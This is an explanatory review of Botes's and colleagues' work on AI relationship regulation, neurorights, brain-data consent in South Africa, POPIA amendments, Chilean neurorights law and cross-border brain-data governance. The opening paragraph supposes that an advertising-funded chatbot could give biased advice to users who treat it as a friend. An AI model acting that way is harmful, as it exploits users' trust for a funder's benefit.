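The AI Act classes certain educational systems as high-risk, but Earp and colleagues think the rules should also consider the user's relationship with the system. A tutor for young children could create emotional dependence, whereas one for adults mainly raises questions of transparency and fair access. They suggest that regulators could require companies to state publicly what role a system is meant to play, and then survey users to check whether they see it that way. Companies would also have to disclose how they make money, since a chatbot funded by advertising might give biased advice to someone who regards it as a friend. The authors suggest that age limits may be necessary for young children's relationships with AI.

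Disclosing the source of funding is probably the most useful of these proposals, because it addresses a conflict of interest that users cannot easily see. Rules based on roles would be harder to enforce when one chatbot can serve as a tutor, a friend and a fitness coach. The authors recognise this difficulty and also accept that companies could make incomplete declarations.

The psychological evidence is still limited. In an American sample, relational norms predicted people's moral judgements better than family ties or social closeness did, but the judgements concerned relationships between humans. Evidence that habits carry over from AI to people is mixed. Earp and colleagues cite early findings that AI agents lead people to expect immediate help from humans too, but also a 2019 study in which politeness to digital assistants had no effect on politeness to people. Five of the authors, not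 including Botes, called for more research in a separate article, *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, 2025).

The 62-author paper appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and no journal seems to have published it since. Botes does not appear to have published her own statement on AI law in 2026. Her September 2026 editorial is about neurotechnology.

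## Brain data and neurotechnology law

Botes's work on neurotechnology dates from 2022, when she published a paper on brain-computer interfaces and human rights at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. She discussed distinct new rights to mental privacy, personal identity, free will and fair access to cognitive enhancement, because the drafters of the post-war human rights declarations did not foresee such devices. She also contributed to a 2024 article on the security of these interfaces.

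Lawyers call rights of this kind neurorights. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, suggested that existing human rights might not be enough. They proposed four rights, including mental privacy, which protects a person's brain data and mental states from unauthorised access, and cognitive liberty, the freedom to control one's own thinking without coercion. Critics object that campaigners turned neurorights into a slogan before anyone had worked out their content. Ienca, Fins and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data*, left open whether neurorights should be new rights or new interpretations of old ones, such as privacy and freedom of thought. Botes and her co-authors have since given more than one answer for South Africa.

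### Consent and Ubuntu

Botes, Labuschaigne and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding the Brain, Respecting the Person*, argue that individual consent is not enough for neurotechnology in South Africa, partly because of the nature of the data. Brain recordings are hard to anonymise, may expose emotions a person never chose to disclose, and may later be used in ways nobody could have described on the original consent form.

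Their other reasons concern the people who give consent. Consent forms are typically in English or Afrikaans and require a high level of literacy. Translation only partly helps, since the Zulu term for schizophrenia, *ukuphambana*, means roughly "madness". Poor patients may join a study to get access to care. Many people also make health decisions with relatives, elders or healers, and some rural isiZulu and Sesotho speakers regard the head as the home of ancestral wisdom. For them, placing electrodes on the head may be a spiritual matter, which standard forms don't cover.

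The authors turn to Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through community, and draw on three philosophers who disagree about it. Metz bases human dignity on the capacity for relationships with others, which makes consent a continuing social process. Van Niekerk sees Ubuntu as an ideal of personal excellence, so a conversation about consent should help people grow morally. Molefe thinks African ethics is ultimately about the individual's character and that the community only supports it, so the decision to consent must be the person's own.

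Botes and her co-authors combine the three views in one layered model. The model works when everyone agrees, but Metz's and Molefe's views could lead to different results if a family objected to a study that a patient wanted to join. Botes and her co-authors want to protect individual autonomy in such cases but give no procedure for it. They do recognise the danger of paternalism when elders judge whether someone is ready to decide, and note that communal healing ceremonies can expose private matters.

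They propose tiered, dynamic consent. If a hospital wanted to record a woman's brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, she would decide separately whether it could use the recording to diagnose her, train an algorithm or develop a commercial product. Researchers would return to her at set points so that she could review, change or withdraw each permission. They would explain the science with pictures and comparisons, such as calling beta and gamma brain waves cousins. She could also consult her family or a spiritual adviser. Nobody should ask for her consent immediately after a psychiatric diagnosis.

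The main evidence that this can work comes from The Lαβ, a research initiative that records people's EEG during activities such as drumming, meditation and freestyle rap. Some participants regarded their brain data as sacred and preferred not to have it interpreted, so the researchers let them choose whether, when and how to see it. The case study doesn't measure whether participants understood more or felt freer to refuse. Two of the article's authors, Becky Inkster and Mark Sheppard, are affiliated with The Lαβ. Withdrawal also has a limit, because a company that has trained an AI system on someone's brain data may be unable to remove what the system has learned. The article touches on this in its criticism of the GDPR.

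The five authors also want communities to share in the benefits of research, which goes further than the 2021 article on data commercialisation by Botes, Labuschaigne and Olckers. Their model is a 2019 agreement under which the rooibos tea industry pays 1.5% of the farm gate price each year into a trust for the San and Khoi communities, whose traditional knowledge it uses. This would be harder to do with brain data, because rooibos has a market price and identifiable knowledge holders, whereas a dataset may combine recordings from thousands of unrelated people.

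Botes and colleagues argue that the brain needs special legal protection. They describe hacked EEG headsets, a predictive policing tool that mistook signs of stress for criminal intent, and a cancer trial in which an AI system misread brain signals. They do not name the police force, the hospital or the companies, so the cases illustrate possible harms but do not establish that they are common. They call for *sui generis* neurorights, a separate legal category. They also cite a UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology and date it to 2021, but the correct year appears to be 2025, as given in *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of brain-computer interfaces for speech.

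### Naming neural data in POPIA

A second article by the same five authors, *Contextualising Mental Privacy in South Africa* (Botes, Labuschaigne and colleagues, 2026), sets out their legislative proposal more fully. They want Parliament to amend POPIA to list neural and mental health data as special personal information. Anyone processing such data would need explicit consent, could collect only what was necessary and would have to meet stricter security standards.

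The amendment would make the most difference outside medicine. Hospital EEG recordings and most psychiatric diagnoses are already health information. But if an employer buys headsets marketed as measuring concentration, the seller could argue that the readings are neither health nor biometric information. The amendment would settle that argument by naming neural data. Colorado has similarly added neural data to the sensitive data covered by its privacy law, according to *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*.

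There is a good case against defining protection by the source of the data. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) favours laws based on use, arguing that they protect basic researchers without halting science. A brain scan in a memory study and a headset reading sold to an advertiser are both neural data, but they carry very different risks. Some of the five authors' other proposals do address use. They would prohibit selling mental health and cognitive data without explicit, culturally informed consent, and require companies to publish an ethical impact assessment for each app or device.

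The second article gives a more careful account of South African culture than the first. The authors warn against treating openness about private matters as an African trait, because colonial and apartheid officials forced people to submit to searches and psychiatric examinations. In many divination practices, the client says nothing at first and waits for the healer to reveal the problem, which tests whether the healer is genuine. Healing today often mixes ancestral, Christian and biomedical ideas. In a national survey, about 9% of adults had consulted a traditional healer for a mental or emotional problem, and more had gone to a religious leader. Healers could therefore help some patients with consent decisions, but a consent system could not assume that most patients want their help.

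Adding a new category to POPIA may not be enough, because it would still have to be enforced. From 2015, the Gauteng health department moved about 1,500 psychiatric patients out of Life Esidimeni facilities, many of them to unlicensed and poorly equipped organisations, and 144 died. Botes and colleagues use the case to argue for stronger safeguards, but the patients already had constitutional and statutory rights, and the failure was largely in enforcing them.

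### Lessons from Chile

In April 2026, Botes and T Naidoo published *Before the mind is touched*, an article on what South Africa can learn from Chile, the first country to put neurorights into its constitution. They contributed equally to the article, which formed part of Naidoo's PhD research at the University of KwaZulu-Natal.

Chile adopted the amendment in October 2021, during the constitutional debate that followed mass protests in 2019. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, a leading advocate of neurorights, worked directly with Chilean legislators. The new clause requires science and technology to serve people and to respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislation to "especially protect cerebral activity, as well as the information derived from it".

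The Supreme Court applied the clause in August 2023 in *Girardi v Emotiv*, a case about brainwave data from a consumer EEG headset. It held that the data belonged to the most intimate sphere of the person and ordered the company to delete them. It also told the authorities to stop sales of such devices unless the devices met the constitutional standard.

Botes and Naidoo argue that South Africa already has the necessary rights, since its constitution protects privacy, bodily and psychological integrity, and freedom of thought and opinion. Their main point is that courts usually apply those rights after someone has obtained the information, when no remedy can make it private again.

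In their clearest example, Botes and Naidoo imagine a variation on the identity parade. Police show photographs to a suspect, instead of a line of people to a witness, while software tracks the suspect's eyes. If the suspect looks longer at one face, investigators treat this as evidence that the suspect recognises that person.

No statute clearly requires the police to ask a judge before tracking a suspect's eyes. The Criminal Procedure Act's warrant rules mainly cover searching places and seizing objects, and eye tracking with a camera involves neither. POPIA makes allowances for criminal investigations, so the police could argue that they don't need consent. The suspect's main protection would be section 35(5) of the constitution, which requires courts to exclude evidence obtained in violation of rights if admitting it would make the trial unfair or otherwise harm the administration of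 justice. A judge might exclude the eye-tracking results under this section, but only after the police had collected them.

Existing cases do not settle how a court would treat such a test. In *Minister of Safety and Security v Xaba*, the court refused to treat surgery to extract evidence from a suspect's body as an ordinary investigative power. In *S v Orrie*, the court accepted that taking blood for DNA profiling without consent intruded on privacy but could in principle be justified. Eye tracking is much less physically invasive than either, so a court could underestimate what it reveals. Botes and Naidoo think the law should compare it with other searches for intimate information.

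They propose a short statute, or amendments to POPIA and the Criminal Procedure Act, for any method that accesses, infers, predicts or shapes mental content. Before using eye tracking, the police would have to convince a judge that it was reliable and necessary and that a less intrusive method would not work. The judge's order would specify the device, the procedure, the maximum length of the test and the permitted uses of the results. The police would also have to keep full records and delete the data on time. Reliability would probably be the hardest requirement to meet, because people look longer at a face for many reasons.

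Prior approval would be required only in high-risk or coercive settings, including criminal investigations, custody, compulsory psychiatric assessment, workplace monitoring and school discipline. Ordinary consumer and therapeutic uses would not need it. The medicines regulator could certify clinical devices, and the Information Regulator would oversee the handling of data. It is less clear who would approve monitoring at work or school, because the proposal allows for independent oversight by someone other than a judge but does not specify who.

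Chile's example supports early intervention less strongly than the article's main argument suggests. In *Girardi*, the court ordered the deletion of data a company had already collected, and Chile's bill to regulate neurotechnology was still a proposal when Botes and Naidoo wrote. They acknowledge that the ruling's practical effect is disputed and that Chile's focus on the brain could leave out eye tracking and voice analysis. Their case for prior authorisation relies more on South Africa's search warrant system.

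In a report dated August 2026, United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres recommends that states prohibit the compulsory or coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems, including lie detection based on brain signals, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). This goes further than Botes and Naidoo, who would let a judge authorise some of the same methods. Guterres also warns that courts could one day admit brain signals from gaming or wellness headsets as evidence, according to allAfrica's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?* (2026). His recommendations are not binding, and a ban on neurotechnology might not cover eye tracking, which does not record brain activity.

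### Did Botes change her mind?

The 2025 article calls for distinct neurorights, whereas Botes and Naidoo say that no constitutional amendment is needed now. This difference may not reflect a change of mind, because the co-authors are different and the articles were not published in the order they were submitted. Botes and her four co-authors submitted the POPIA article in February 2025, four months before the one on Ubuntu and consent, but it did not appear until about May 2026, after the article with Naidoo.

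The two positions are also closer than they look. The five authors support neurorights in general terms, but their main legal proposal is an ordinary amendment to POPIA. Botes and Naidoo leave room for explicit neurorights if existing rights prove too weak. Their position perhaps differs more from Botes's 2022 paper, although that paper concerned human rights in general, not the South African constitution.

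A more practical disagreement is over what should trigger protection. For the five authors it is a type of data, while for Botes and Naidoo it is mostly the act of inferring someone's thoughts. The second approach better protects the suspect at the identity parade, because a camera pointed at the eyes does not obviously collect neural data. But it needs clearer limits, because a rule that covers any method of inferring mental states could, read literally, apply to a detective who watches a suspect's face.

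### BRIDGE and the Global South

Botes's current job concerns how scientists can lawfully share brain data across borders. Pestilli's BRIDGE project, which has three years of Wellcome Trust funding, is developing an international data governance framework, a common set of rules and procedures for storing, protecting, using and sharing brain data. The idea goes back at least to 2021, when Eke, Bernard and colleagues pointed out in *International data governance for neuroscience* that neuroscience data cross borders but the rules governing them usually apply only within one jurisdiction. Damian Eke is now a BRIDGE co-investigator.

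A 2020 review cited in The Transmitter's *Sharing Africa's brain data* found that people of African descent make up, on average, less than 5% of participants in research on brain disorders. BRIDGE is collecting information in Africa, South America, Europe and North America through workshops and regional ambassadors for technology, ethics, law and the experience of living with a brain condition. BRIDGE members have also published the first MRI dataset from Nigeria, after persuading individual diagnostic centres to contribute scans.

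Amadi Ihunwo, a co-investigator at the University of the Witwatersrand, told The Transmitter that researchers should recognise communal consent where it exists and involve African scientists from the start. Botes and her co-authors took a similar position in 2025. BRIDGE can train scientists to use free tools, but it has no dedicated money for data storage hardware, which many African institutions lack.

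BRIDGE's undated advertisement *Hiring New Postdoc!* gives an idea of what Botes's legal research for the project involves, though the post advertised may not be hers. The postdoc would collect and compare different countries' laws on brain imaging data, provide legal guidance for the framework and lead publications showing that the framework could work.

*Global brain research in the era of national data sovereignty* (Ray, Botes and colleagues, 2026) describes how governments increasingly treat data as national assets and restrict their movement, while brain research depends on large datasets from many countries. Botes and Naidoo borrow the paper's definition of neurodata, which covers information derived directly or indirectly from the nervous system. It includes both raw recordings and computer models that can still be used to infer something about a person's mental state.

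That breadth helps protect people after a company has processed their recordings, but could make ordinary research harder. A Nigerian hospital that shared a trained model with a laboratory in Texas might have to follow the same rules as if it had sent the scans. Botes's South African articles mostly recommend tighter controls on brain data, while BRIDGE needs rules that allow data transfers. The two aims are compatible if the rules distinguish research from commercial or police use, and the ability to make that distinction is also the main argument for regulating by use.

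Botes also co-edited a collection on legal and ethical reforms for neurotechnology in the Global South for *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience*. In their September 2026 editorial, Botes and colleagues draw four commitments from the contributions. The first is to define concepts precisely and show evidence of identifiable harm, which would answer much of the criticism that neurorights are too vague. Others include fair access to useful technology and basic care, and a real say for the communities involved.

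Two contributors, Olalde-Mathieu and Licea-Haquet, argue that participation is a scientific requirement as well as an ethical one, because models based largely on Western populations may not work elsewhere. Another, Saracini, points out that mental privacy is of little use to people who cannot get basic neurological care, or whose data produce benefits only in other countries.
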